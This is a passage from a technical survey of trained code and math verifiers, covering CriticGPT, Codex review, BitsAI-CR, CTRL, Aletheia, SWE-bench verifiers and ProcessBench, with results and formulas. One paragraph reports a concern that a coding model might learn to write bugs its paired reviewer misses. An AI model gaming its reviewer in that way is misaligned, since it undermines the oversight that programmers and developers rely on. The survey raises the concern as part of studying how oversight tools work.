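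In a less encouraging experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition programming problem was correct, without running the code. Tests had already established the right answer. Critiques did not significantly change how often the contractors chose correctly. The critic was an early version without search, and it wrote one critique for each solution, whereas finding a correct solution had taken many samples. Despite these limitations, the experiment directly tested whether better critiques lead people to better verdicts, which most of the other experiments assumed.

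Saunders and colleagues had worried that models might recognise flaws they can't name. McAleese and colleagues found some evidence of the reverse with CriticGPT. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively concluded that training a classifier does not bring out everything a model knows about a program's faults.

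### Bugs found and bugs invented

A critic that makes more claims will catch more bugs, but it is also more likely to make false claims. Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that models that caught more bugs also invented more.

With reinforcement learning alone, the critic raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT but was sometimes less comprehensive on natural errors. One reason was its smaller training budget. Another was that it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. Planted bugs were also more severe than natural ones and harder for people to spot, which makes them somewhat unrepresentative of the errors that usually occur. Adding the search made CriticGPT more comprehensive than ChatGPT on both planted and natural errors, and it still reported fewer nonexistent problems.

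McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as still quite high, and it was far above the rate for human reviewers. For example, CriticGPT found the real security hole in the program that was supposed to open files only inside /safedir, but it also objected that the program opened files only for reading, which nobody had asked to change. On another program, which encrypts text, at least one of its comments described a bug that did not exist.

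Raising the bonus in the search makes the critic miss fewer problems but invent more. At a low bonus it seldom invents any and writes two highlights on average, compared with five at a high bonus. Nobody knows which setting would produce the best training data for a model like ChatGPT. To find out, OpenAI would have had to repeat its data collection at every setting.

Adding a person gave a better trade-off between comprehensiveness and invented bugs than the critic achieved alone at any search setting. Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's own. But when people compared each with the work of an unaided reviewer, they preferred the joint reviews no more often than the critic's unedited ones (60.4% and 62.8%, with overlapping margins of error). The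 contractors seem to have helped mainly by deleting false claims. This safeguard was imperfect, since OpenAI reported that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

### Trained reviewers in everyday use

CriticGPT read short pieces of code, typically 300 to 400 tokens, and could not look at other files. In a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a shared code base, the bug may lie in how a change affects a file that it doesn't touch. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) call CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment, although Trębacz helped create it. Its replacement is part of GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for programming. This reviewer reasons before it comments, searches the whole repository and runs code.

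Its designers cared more about avoiding false alarms than about catching every bug, because programmers stop reading a tool that wastes their time. They wanted comments that maximise

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a comment has a 70% chance of being right, takes 5 minutes to check and wastes another 10 if it is wrong. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour saves 0.7 × 60 − 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 34 minutes on average. For a style comment that would save 8 minutes, the average is 0.7 × 8 − 5 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.4 minutes, so the reviewer should not make it. Trębacz and colleagues add that the priority is reversed for a checker that supplies rewards during training. It should catch as many mistakes as it can, even if it is somewhat oversensitive, so they advise against using one checker for both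 jobs.

OpenAI also compared its trained reviewer with a prompted reasoning model, GPT-5. When GPT-5 was shown only the change under review, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it found more of the important problems and raised fewer false alarms, without any extra training. GPT-5.1-Codex, which was trained specifically for code review, had higher precision and recall than GPT-5 with repository access. Dedicated training therefore still helped in late 2025, but the evidence is OpenAI's own, and the two models differ in more than this training. CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, similarly found that GPT-5-Codex's comments on 25 difficult pull requests had about 35% higher precision than GPT-5's, with nearly the same coverage of bugs. However, the sample was small, and CodeRabbit had changed its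 product at around the same time.

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside it. Programmers inside OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human work.

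These are useful measures of whether people find the comments worth acting on, but a change in the code doesn't prove that the bug is gone. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion, and fixing the bug, which such figures tend to combine. It cites a deployment at the manufacturer Beko where people resolved 73.8% of the automated comments, which by itself shows only that they closed those discussions.

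In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz (2025) said that even experienced engineers struggled to judge whether comments were right on code they didn't maintain. She had more than once dismissed a comment on her own code and found, after an hour of investigation, that it was correct. This is a problem for both training and evaluation, because the method depends on people judging comments better than the model does. She also warned that programmers had begun to treat a clean review as a guarantee, and that the reviewer and the model that writes the code are both part of Codex, so the model might learn to write bugs that the reviewer misses. OpenAI had no direct way to measure this, though the reviewer had remained about as effective on Codex's code as on people's.

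### What other companies have measured

In *BitsAI-CR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) built training data from 120,000 comments from ByteDance's past human reviews and automatic code-checking tools, sorted under 219 rules. One fine-tuned model looks for violations of these rules, and a second fine-tuned model decides, with a Yes or No, whether to keep each comment. Each day, people label a sample of the comments that programmers received. If the labels show that a rule has low precision, comments made under it go back into the training data. Over 18 weeks, precision rose from about 25% to a peak of 75%, and the system reached more than 12,000 weekly users.

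On ByteDance's own test set, the first of these models had a precision of 57.0% before any filtering, compared with 7.7% for the same base model without training. The test counted a comment as correct only if it matched a known violation of the company's rules, so a prompted model could lose points for a sensible comment that the rules don't cover. A version trained on the same quantity of past reviews, but without sorting them by rule, reached only 16.8%, so most of the gain came from teaching the model what this company wants its reviewers to say.

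The fuller form of GenRM writes its rationale before the verdict. Sun and colleagues tried that order for their filter, and also trained a model to give its verdict first and then explain it. When using the verdict-first model, they could stop it after the first token.

| What the filter learned to write | Precision | Recall | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 63.3% | 77.5% | 1.7 seconds |
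| Reasoning, then verdict | 65.8% | 81.8% | 31 seconds |
| Verdict, then reasoning | 77.1% | 69.0% | 1.7 seconds |

ByteDance chose the version that gives its verdict first because it was more precise and faster. Part of its higher precision may come from being stricter, since it rejected 55% of all comments while the version that reasons first rejected 30%, so the result doesn't show that reasoning first is useless. A different cut-off might have closed much of the precision gap, but the version that reasons first would still have been slower.

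Programmers later changed the lines the system flagged in 26.7% of cases for Go, the language where it worked best. For comments by human reviewers at ByteDance, the rate was between 35% and 46%. Programmers may change a flagged line for reasons unrelated to the comment, so both rates probably overstate somewhat how often they acted on the comments.

Speed and cost can justify training a critic even when a prompted model reviews better. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, used reinforcement learning to train a small bug detector for Windsurf, a code editor. Before training, the model trailed Claude Opus 4.6 in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by 0.09 on tests like its training data and by 0.49 on unfamiliar ones. Training closed the first gap and reduced the second to 0.29. According to Applied Compute, which trained the detector with Windsurf's maker,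 Cognition, Opus 4.6 was the only existing model good enough for the product, but it was too slow and expensive to run on demand. The trained detector is about ten times faster.

Other companies have improved their reviewers without training a model. Cursor, which makes another code editor, ran several bug-finding passes over the same change, gave each pass the parts of the change in a different order, and combined the results by majority vote. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security reviewer built from a mixture of prompts. Programmers on one production line accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% on Java, but the trial lasted only a week, and acceptance stayed low on the other line. These rates aren't comparable to OpenAI's 52.7%, because accepting a comment is different from changing the code, and the programmers and bugs also differed.

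An outside measurement puts several deployed reviewers on one scale. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, collected public pull requests and used a small prompted model to work out which suggestions programmers had acted on. Precision here is the share of a tool's suggestions that led to a change, and recall is the share of the problems fixed after the review that the tool had pointed out. For a month in the spring of 2026, the results included these:

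| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76.1% | 46.9% |
| Cursor | 68.5% | 34.5% |
| Codex | 67.4% | 33.7% |
| Copilot | 60.9% | 33.8% |
| Claude | 59.1% | 45.8% |
| CodeRabbit | 55.4% | 49.9% |

Codex favors precision over recall, as its designers wanted. About two thirds of its suggestions led to a change, but it didn't mention about two thirds of the problems that were fixed. Its training didn't put it clearly ahead of the other tools, though each tool reviewed different projects and the software around the model also matters a great deal. When the group ran frontier models in a simple review program, precision on a fixed set of 50 pull requests was about 16%, compared with a median of 44.5% for commercial tools. All the tools did worse on large changes. F1 was nearly 28 points lower on changes of 1,000 lines or more than on changes of at most 50 lines, mainly because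 the tools missed more problems, so CriticGPT's results on short programs are weak evidence of how it would do on large ones.

Experts read 150 of the tools' comments and judged that 60.7% described a real problem. The tools they rated as more accurate also tended to have higher precision in the main measurement. The paper discloses that two of its authors work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools are in the ranking.

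The same records could also replace some of the contractors. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer comments that programmers had acted on over those they had ignored, which raised its F1 by 3.3 points. When they swapped the labels, training the model to prefer the ignored comments, it scored 6 to 9 points lower than with the real labels. Programmers produce these labels during their ordinary work, but they leave some real bugs unfixed, so the model is trained to treat comments pointing out those bugs as bad.

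## Training a code checker from program tests

Competition sites have published thousands of programming problems with tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. A developer can use these tests to train a checker and then apply it to requests that have no tests. Running a program is cheaper than paying a reviewer, and a good set of tests catches bugs that a reviewer would miss. But a test result only shows whether the program passed on some input. It doesn't identify the faulty line or suggest a repair, so a model can't learn to write critiques directly from it.

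Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, found an indirect way to score critiques with tests, which they call CTRL. A generator, the model that writes the programs, attempts a problem. The critic reads the problem and the program and writes a critique, and the generator revises its program after reading it. Software then runs the revised program. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. In symbols, training maximises the average of

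*R*(*y*), where *c* ~ *Q*(*c* | *x*, *y*′) and *y* ~ π(*y* | *x*, *y*′, *c*)

Here *x* is the problem, *y*′ the original program, *c* the critique and *y* the revised program. *Q* is the critic and π is the generator. Both start as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, but training updates only the critic. It uses 18,820 competition problems from the TACO dataset. After training, the critic works without tests.

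Each critique has an analysis, a list of suggestions and a final judgement of "Correct" or "Incorrect". Revision stops when the judgement is "Correct". The reward alone would encourage the critic to give the solution outright, so the prompt forbids this.

This reward is harder to earn by luck than one for a Yes-or-No verdict, because a worthless critique will seldom turn a failing program into one that passes every test. But the reward depends only on what the generator does with the critique, so a critique that describes a nonexistent bug still earns full reward if the rewritten program happens to pass. The reviewers who trained CriticGPT could give such a critique a lower rating.

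### Critiques written with test results in view

The critic helped little before training. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the generator solved 7.88% on its first attempt and 8.36% after revising with critiques from an untrained copy of itself. When Xie and colleagues had that copy base its critiques on the test results, the share rose to 11.76%. Giving the generator the raw test results without a critique yielded only 8.97%. So the model could explain failures fairly well when it was given the test results.

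The first stage of training relies on this ability. Software ran each program and turned the outcome into a hint for the critic.

| Outcome of the tests | Hint |
|---|---|
| Passes all | The program is correct, so keep the feedback short and positive |
| Fails all | The program is entirely wrong, so advise a fresh start |
| Passes some | A test's input, the expected output and the actual output |
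| Crashes | The code and the error message |

The group told the critic not to mention the hint and discarded critiques that did. It then fine-tuned the critic to produce the remaining critiques from only the problem and the program. GenRM treats reference solutions the same way.

Fine-tuning improved the critic's verdicts, raising macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for passing and failing programs, from 61.19 to 68.55. But the generator solved 8.36% of the problems whether the critiques came from the fine-tuned critic or the untrained one. The fine-tuned critic led the generator to repair more programs (3.52% of all problems, compared with 2.30%) but also to break more correct ones (3.03%, compared with 1.82%). One likely reason is that the training critiques drew on test results that the critic doesn't receive when it is used, so it learned to describe failures confidently without evidence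 that they occur.

### Scoring critiques against each other

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, the method OpenAI used for CriticGPT. PPO usually relies on a value network, a second model that predicts the reward an unfinished text will earn. Comparing the predictions with the actual reward shows which parts of the text helped. The predictions were unstable for critiques. The group thinks this is because a critique's accuracy, completeness and tone all affect the revision, so the critique works or fails as a whole and the network could not learn which part had earned the reward.

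They replaced PPO with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value network. The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, and the generator makes one revision from each. If *R*ᵢ is the reward for critique *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose two of the eight revisions pass. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The two successful critiques each have an advantage of 1.73, and the six others have −0.58. Training makes the two more probable and the six less so. If all eight revisions pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the critic learns nothing from that program. Training therefore concentrates on programs where the choice of critique makes a difference.

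The full objective, averaged over the group, is

min(ρᵢ *A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ) − β × KL

The ratio ρᵢ is the critique's probability under the updated critic divided by its probability when the critic wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio within a narrow range. If ε is 0.2, making a successful critique more than 1.2 times as probable doesn't increase the objective further, which limits how much one lucky revision can change the critic. The KL term measures how far the critic has moved from a reference copy, and β, here 0.001, sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

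The rewards are still noisy because the generator can implement a good suggestion incorrectly. GRPO reduces this noise by comparing critiques of the same program, so a critique doesn't get credit just because the problem was easy.

### How far repeated revision can go

A generator can revise a program several times, with a new critique each time. Xie and colleagues model this with two probabilities. Let *k* be the chance that a correct program is still correct after a round, and *r* the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. If a share *p* of the programs is correct before a round, the share afterwards is

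*p*′ = *k* × *p* + *r* × (1 − *p*)

Their example of a strong critic has *k* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.3. From a start of 10% correct, one round gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36%. A second round gives 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.516, or 51.6%. The share stops rising when repairs and damage balance, which happens at

*p* = *r* / (1 − *k* + *r*)

For the strong critic this limit is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. A weaker critic with *k* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.15 reaches 20.5% after one round, and its limit is 33%. Damage matters more as the share of correct programs grows, because more programs can be broken and fewer need repair. If the weaker critic repaired twice as many programs but broke just as many, its limit would be only 50%.

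The group also simulated using an imperfect checker to choose one program from all the rounds. Good critiques with a weaker checker could do better than independent attempts with a stronger one.

### Results on competition problems

These results are for CodeContests with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. Repairs and damage are shares of all problems after one round, so CTRL's result is 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76.

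| Critic | Solved after one round | Repaired | Broken | Solved after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | | | |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 9.21% |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% | 12.48% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 16.24% |

After one round, CTRL's trained critic did as well without test results as its untrained version had done with them. It repaired slightly fewer programs than GPT-4o but came out ahead because it broke fewer than half as many working ones. The absolute numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 165 problems attempted five times each, which would put CTRL's lead over GPT-4o at about two problems per attempt at the set after one round and about six after five rounds.

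In the first round, CTRL kept 89% of the correct programs, nearly as many as the hypothetical strong critic, but repaired only about 5% of the wrong ones, far below that critic's 30%. If CTRL's rates had held, the generator would have solved about 22% of the problems after five rounds instead of 16.24%. Easy repairs presumably come first and leave harder problems for later rounds. A wrong program that the critic judges "Correct" also gets no further revision. For the untrained critic, the same calculation gives a limit of just under 10%, and the generator's solve rate was close to that after five rounds.

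Reinforcement learning improved the critiques far more than the verdicts. Macro F1 was 68.55 after fine-tuning and only 69.10 after reinforcement learning, while the share of problems solved after one round rose from 8.36% to 11.76%. About two thirds of that gain came from breaking fewer programs. Someone who only wants to know whether a program is correct could therefore stop after fine-tuning. The final verdicts were still not good. Xie and colleagues list F1 scores of 93.19 for passing programs and 45.02 for failing ones, but those labels are probably swapped, since only about 8% of the generator's programs pass. If so, the critic recognised failing programs easily but was poor at recognising correct ones. On JudgeBench, a collection of paired answers written by GPT-4o, the critic picked the better answer 64.3% of the time, about as often as stronger prompted models.

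CTRL also helped when GPT-4o wrote the programs, although the critic had trained only with the weaker Qwen model. GPT-4o solved 20.61% of CodeContests problems without critiques and 25.45% after five rounds of critiques from CTRL. Five rounds of its own critiques left it at 20.61%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, both prompted critics did better than the trained one.

| Critic for GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench | One round | Five rounds |
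|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 33.39% | 34.11% |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 34.82% | 35.18% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 35.36% | 35.54% |

GPT-4o solved 32.32% without critique. The differences are again only one or two problems, so the ranking may be due to chance, but there is no sign in these results that training helped.

Programs revised on CTRL's advice were also slower. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator, 16.61% of them timed out on LiveCodeBench, compared with 10.54% of the original programs and 8.93% of those revised with GPT-4o's critiques. One published critique suggests how this can happen. The problem is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counted each kind quickly and added the totals, so it counted substrings of both kinds twice. For the string 10 and *k* = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. The critique identified the overlap,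 but it also wrongly stated that the program failed to consider every substring, and it recommended checking them one at a time with nested loops. That would give the right answer but take far longer on a long string. Subtracting the substrings counted twice would have fixed the bug without slowing the program down.

The critic's size also matters. In trials before any training, Xie and colleagues gave critics of three sizes the test results. The 7-billion-parameter critic did not improve the programs of any generator, while the 32-billion-parameter critic raised the share of problems solved by a generator of its own size by half. They trained only the 32-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether CTRL would work with a small critic. The results show that training improved Qwen2.5-Coder as a critic, but not whether it would now beat a prompted reasoning model, because the best prompted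 critic in the comparison, GPT-4o, is not a reasoning model.

### Judging programs without running them

A developer who wants a score instead of a critique can train a verifier on programs labeled by tests, much as an answer key labels solutions. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) studied which parts of the training such a verifier needs. The full recipe resembles Heimdall's for mathematics, in which the verifier reasons at length before giving a verdict and reinforcement learning rewards correct verdicts. This takes a lot of compute, so they removed one part at a time.

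Each exercise shows the verifier a problem and two to five programs written by the same model, exactly one of which passes all the tests. The verifier reasons and then picks one as correct. It scores 1 for the right choice, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Guessing succeeds 32.1% of the time. The 50,000 training exercises were easy, because every wrong program failed at least half of its tests. The group then tested the verifiers on new problems of the same kind and on three harder sets. The first had programs by stronger models, and the second had wrong programs that passed 70% to 90% of their tests. In the third, the programs carried misleading labels, such as a claim that a faulty program was the competition's official solution.

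The full recipe used GRPO and let the verifier write up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. One variant used short reasoning. Another used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on good and bad judgements collected before training. A third generated new judgements throughout training but learned only from the correct ones. The table gives the average share of correct choices across the four test sets.

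| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Short reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Fixed set of judgements | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Correct judgements only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

Long reasoning helps the largest model most. The 14-billion-parameter verifier scored only 62.7% when its reasoning was limited to about 4,000 tokens, so most of that gain comes from length. The smallest model depends most on learning from its own fresh judgements. Without them, it did worse than guessing, mainly because fewer than half of its answers ended in a readable choice. Learning from wrong judgements added about 12 or 13 points at every size. Sampling several verdicts from a finished verifier helped only a little and did not make up for leaving out any of these components.

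For the 14-billion-parameter model, the fixed set gives most of the benefit at about a fifth of the cost. Venkatkrishna and colleagues put the cost at $7.09 per training step, including collecting the judgements, compared with $36.99 for the full recipe. Every run had 781 steps, so the totals are roughly $5,500 and $29,000. The cheaper verifier did just as well on the nearly correct programs, with 67.6% against 66.8%. The full recipe was clearly better on programs by stronger models and on those with misleading labels. It was also better at ranking a whole list of programs, which may matter more when the scores serve as rewards.

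The training exercises always contain one correct program, but in use a verifier may be given a set of programs that are all wrong. The group therefore also had the verifiers choose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and choosing a correct program whenever there was one would have solved 26.2%. The 14-billion-parameter verifier solved 24.8% with the full recipe, 23.8% with the fixed set and only 18.6% with short reasoning. The best verifier achieved almost nine tenths of the possible gain over random choice without running any code. Several of the smaller differences in this trial could be due to chance.

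The experiments mostly used one family of models, and the group lacked the resources to repeat runs with different random seeds. Long reasoning was again the most important part in a check with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The tables include only trained verifiers, with random choice as the only baseline. Without the same models' scores before training, readers cannot tell how much of the 80.5% came from training and how much a prompt would have achieved.

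### Practice at judging for the model that writes the code

Tests can also provide exercises that train the generator itself to judge code. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write programs, using the share of tests passed as the reward. For some problems, the model instead judged whether a finished program was correct and received a reward of 1 for the right verdict. Every version trained on the same problems, so models that practiced judging had less practice writing code.

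The best proportion they found was 20%. These are the 4-billion-parameter model's average scores on a set of coding benchmarks:

| Share of judging exercises | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.8 |
| 0% | 45.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

Training only on judging made the model slightly worse at writing programs. Ruan and colleagues suspect that it learned to assess programs at the expense of producing them. At 20%, the larger model also improved, from 49.8 with ordinary training to 51.5. One of the benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, was used to pick the best version of each model, so those scores are probably somewhat inflated. The smaller model's gain over ordinary training is 1.5 points with LiveCodeBench included and 1.2 without it. On four kinds of logic puzzle unrelated to code, the average rose from 48.8 to 52.8.

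However, the trained model did not raise its LiveCodeBench score by checking its own work. It wrote ten programs for each problem and judged each one 64 times, and Ruan and colleagues kept the program with the most favourable verdicts. They attribute the failure to language models being generally unable to judge their own finished answers without the reasoning that led to them. The verifiers in *Aletheia* also saw only the finished programs and chose well, but those programs were written by other models.

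The labels may partly explain this. Ruan and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, so that a correct program wouldn't be labeled wrong because a few tests ran too long. They also removed tests with long inputs, which often catch slow programs. A model trained on these labels learns to accept programs that are nearly right, and a good coder's wrong programs are often nearly right. A developer who wants a checker as well as a better coder should probably label programs more strictly.

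### Verifiers for software agents

A software agent receives a bug report from a real project, looks through the files, runs commands and edits the code to produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the project. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 GitHub issues with hidden tests that check whether a patch resolves the issue. An agent can try the same issue several times, and a verifier can then choose which patch to submit. Many of these verifiers read the whole trajectory, the record of everything the agent did. A trajectory is much longer than a competition program and may include many rounds of commands and output.

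Training data comes from running agents on issues that have tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes an early verifier trained on only 1,318 successful trajectories and as many failed ones. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that with so little data (fewer than 5,000 examples), the share of issues resolved could fall as the verifier got more patches to choose from, because each extra patch was another chance to give a wrong one a very high score. Results improved up to about 25,000 examples and only slightly beyond that.

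Their own verifier has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. Like GenRM's direct verifier, it writes no rationale and takes its score from the probability of "YES". By choosing among 32 attempts, it raised the share of issues resolved from 51.6% to 62.0% for one agent and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one.

A verifier's skill at choosing among patches turned out to be a poor guide to whether it could supply rewards for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a verifier that improved an agent's results by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when they chose among its patches. When used to supply rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other caused training to collapse. The one that worked had a higher AUC, the chance that a verifier scores a random successful trajectory above a random failed one. Its scores were also about three times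 closer to the true success rates. To pick one patch per issue, a verifier only has to score a good patch highest, but in training every score affects the agent.

The mix of training examples had a similar effect. For the weaker agent, the average gap between the scores and the true success rates was 0.08 with two successes to every failure and 0.35 with one success to every eight failures. The share of issues resolved fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%, so a builder who measured only the choice of patches would hardly notice the difference between the two mixes.

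Other verifiers generate text before giving a verdict. The one in *SWE-World* (2026) predicts a test report without running the tests, then judges the patch. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the share of resolved issues from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier trained verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts, and one stopped improving after about five attempts. The written report may explain the gap, but the comparison used the project's own agent, and the project's verifier had presumably been trained on more similar attempts. The verifiers also differed in size and training data.

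A checker can also run code. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained one model to write tests that reproduce the reported bug and another to score trajectories without running anything. Using both worked better than using either alone, because the scores can separate patches that pass the same tests, and a failed test can expose a patch that looks correct. The verifier in *Dockerless* (2026) runs no tests but can search the project with tools before giving its verdict. Most earlier verifiers for agents, like CriticGPT, had only a fixed prompt to judge from.

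Few of these projects compare their verifier with a good prompted judge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports a result for prompting alone, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no training for the task, chose among three patches per issue, each from a different model. The three models resolved 76.1% of issues on average, and picking a correct patch whenever there was one would have resolved 84.4%. Gemini's choices resolved 78.2%. That achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over the average, and it was only seven more issues than the best of the three models resolved alone. The trained verifiers gained more, 7.6 to 13.2 points, but they chose among 8 or 32 attempts and mostly started from weaker agents, which left more room for improvement.

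## Training a verifier to find the wrong step

Answer keys and program tests check only the end result, so a solution can pass with a mistake in the middle. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, through an invalid step. A verifier trained on labels based only on final answers, as GenRM was, learns to accept such solutions.

Solutions that reach the right final answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions written by open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K's grade-school problems and 18.8% of those for MATH's competition problems. The share was 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, two collections of olympiad-level problems. The experts also counted a missing justification as an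 error, so some of these solutions are incomplete rather than false.

A process verifier, also called a process reward model (PRM), judges each step of a solution separately. Training one requires step labels, which mark each step as correct or wrong. People can supply these labels, but slowly. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRM800K, the most widely used set, took 800,000 human labels to cover just 12,000 problems.

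Rollouts are the usual substitute for human annotators. A model is given the solution up to some step and finishes it many times, and the share of completions that reach the known answer is used to estimate whether the step was right. This requires an answer key and a lot of computation, and the resulting labels are unreliable. Zheng and colleagues point out that the labels depend on which model writes the completions, and that a model may reach the right answer despite a wrong step.

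### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to measure how well a checker finds the first wrong step. The checker reads a problem and a solution split into steps, then names the earliest wrong step or reports that there is none. In the solution to Tim's bill, the first error is the $8 charge for the pair of services. Asking only for the first error avoids arguments about whether the later steps are also wrong, since they follow correctly from the $8 to get $18 and then $42.

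The benchmark has 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems from the four collections above. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the group gave them reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more did. The group kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, which removed about 30%. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the cases that experts find hardest to judge are probably underrepresented.

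The score is called F1, but it is not the usual combination of precision and recall. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without:

F1 = 2 × *a*(error) × *a*(correct) / (*a*(error) + *a*(correct))

Suppose a checker is given six solutions with an error and four without. Of the six, it identifies the wrong step correctly in three, picks too late a step in a fourth, and accepts the other two. It accepts three of the four correct solutions. Its accuracy is 50% on the solutions with errors and 75% on the correct ones, so its F1 is 60. Its balanced accuracy would be about 71%, because that metric would count the fourth solution as correctly rejected even though the checker picked the wrong step. A checker that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.

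When the benchmark came out in December 2024, the trained verifiers did badly. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to find the error, scored 87.9 on average, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The best trained process verifier, which Zheng and colleagues had fine-tuned on PRM800K themselves, scored 56.5. Math-Shepherd, trained on rollout labels, scored 31.5. However, the trained verifiers were small (at most 8 billion parameters) and discriminative, so they judged steps without reasoning first.

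### Fine-tuning on a thousand rationales

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, April 2025) combined the two approaches by training a reasoning model to check steps. Training ThinkPRM, its verifier, takes about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of those in PRM800K.

Khalifa and colleagues began by prompting QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to check solutions from PRM800K step by step and mark each step "correct" or "incorrect". The model generated four rationales for each solution or partial solution. They kept a rationale only if it gave a readable verdict on every step, every verdict matched the human label, and it was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped at 1,000 rationales, about half of them for correct solutions.

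They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach reasoning models of four sizes to write such rationales. Training a 14-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half on one GPU. To score a solution, the verifier writes a rationale of up to 8,192 tokens, and the software then appends the question "Is the solution correct?". The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as it was for the summary critics of Saunders and colleagues.

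The step labels matter mainly as a filter. Khalifa and colleagues kept 65,000 rationales when every step had to match its label, and 128,000 when they filtered by the final verdict alone, as GenRM does. The verifier trained on the larger set was substantially worse.

### Where prompted reasoning models fail

Before training, the same models were poor judges, often because they gave no usable verdict. Some started to solve the problem themselves and ended with its answer instead of a yes or no. Others kept reconsidering until they ran out of tokens, or repeated the same sentences in a loop. One 14-billion-parameter model correctly found that step 6 was wrong in a 16-step solution about a continued fraction. It then tried to evaluate the fraction itself, went back and forth between √2 and 1 + √2, and never gave a verdict.

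The models also made ordinary errors of judgment. The same 14-billion-parameter model flagged problems in several steps of a geometry solution but wrongly accepted it "with some reservations", judging that it probably reached the correct answer anyway.

This table gives F1 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, with the share of unusable outputs in brackets. Random guessing scores 39.1, far more than guessing the location of an error could, so Khalifa and colleagues seem to have graded a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution here. These figures are therefore not comparable with o1-mini's 87.9.

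| Model | Prompted | After training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) |
| R1-Qwen, 7 billion | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) |
| R1-Qwen, 14 billion | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) |

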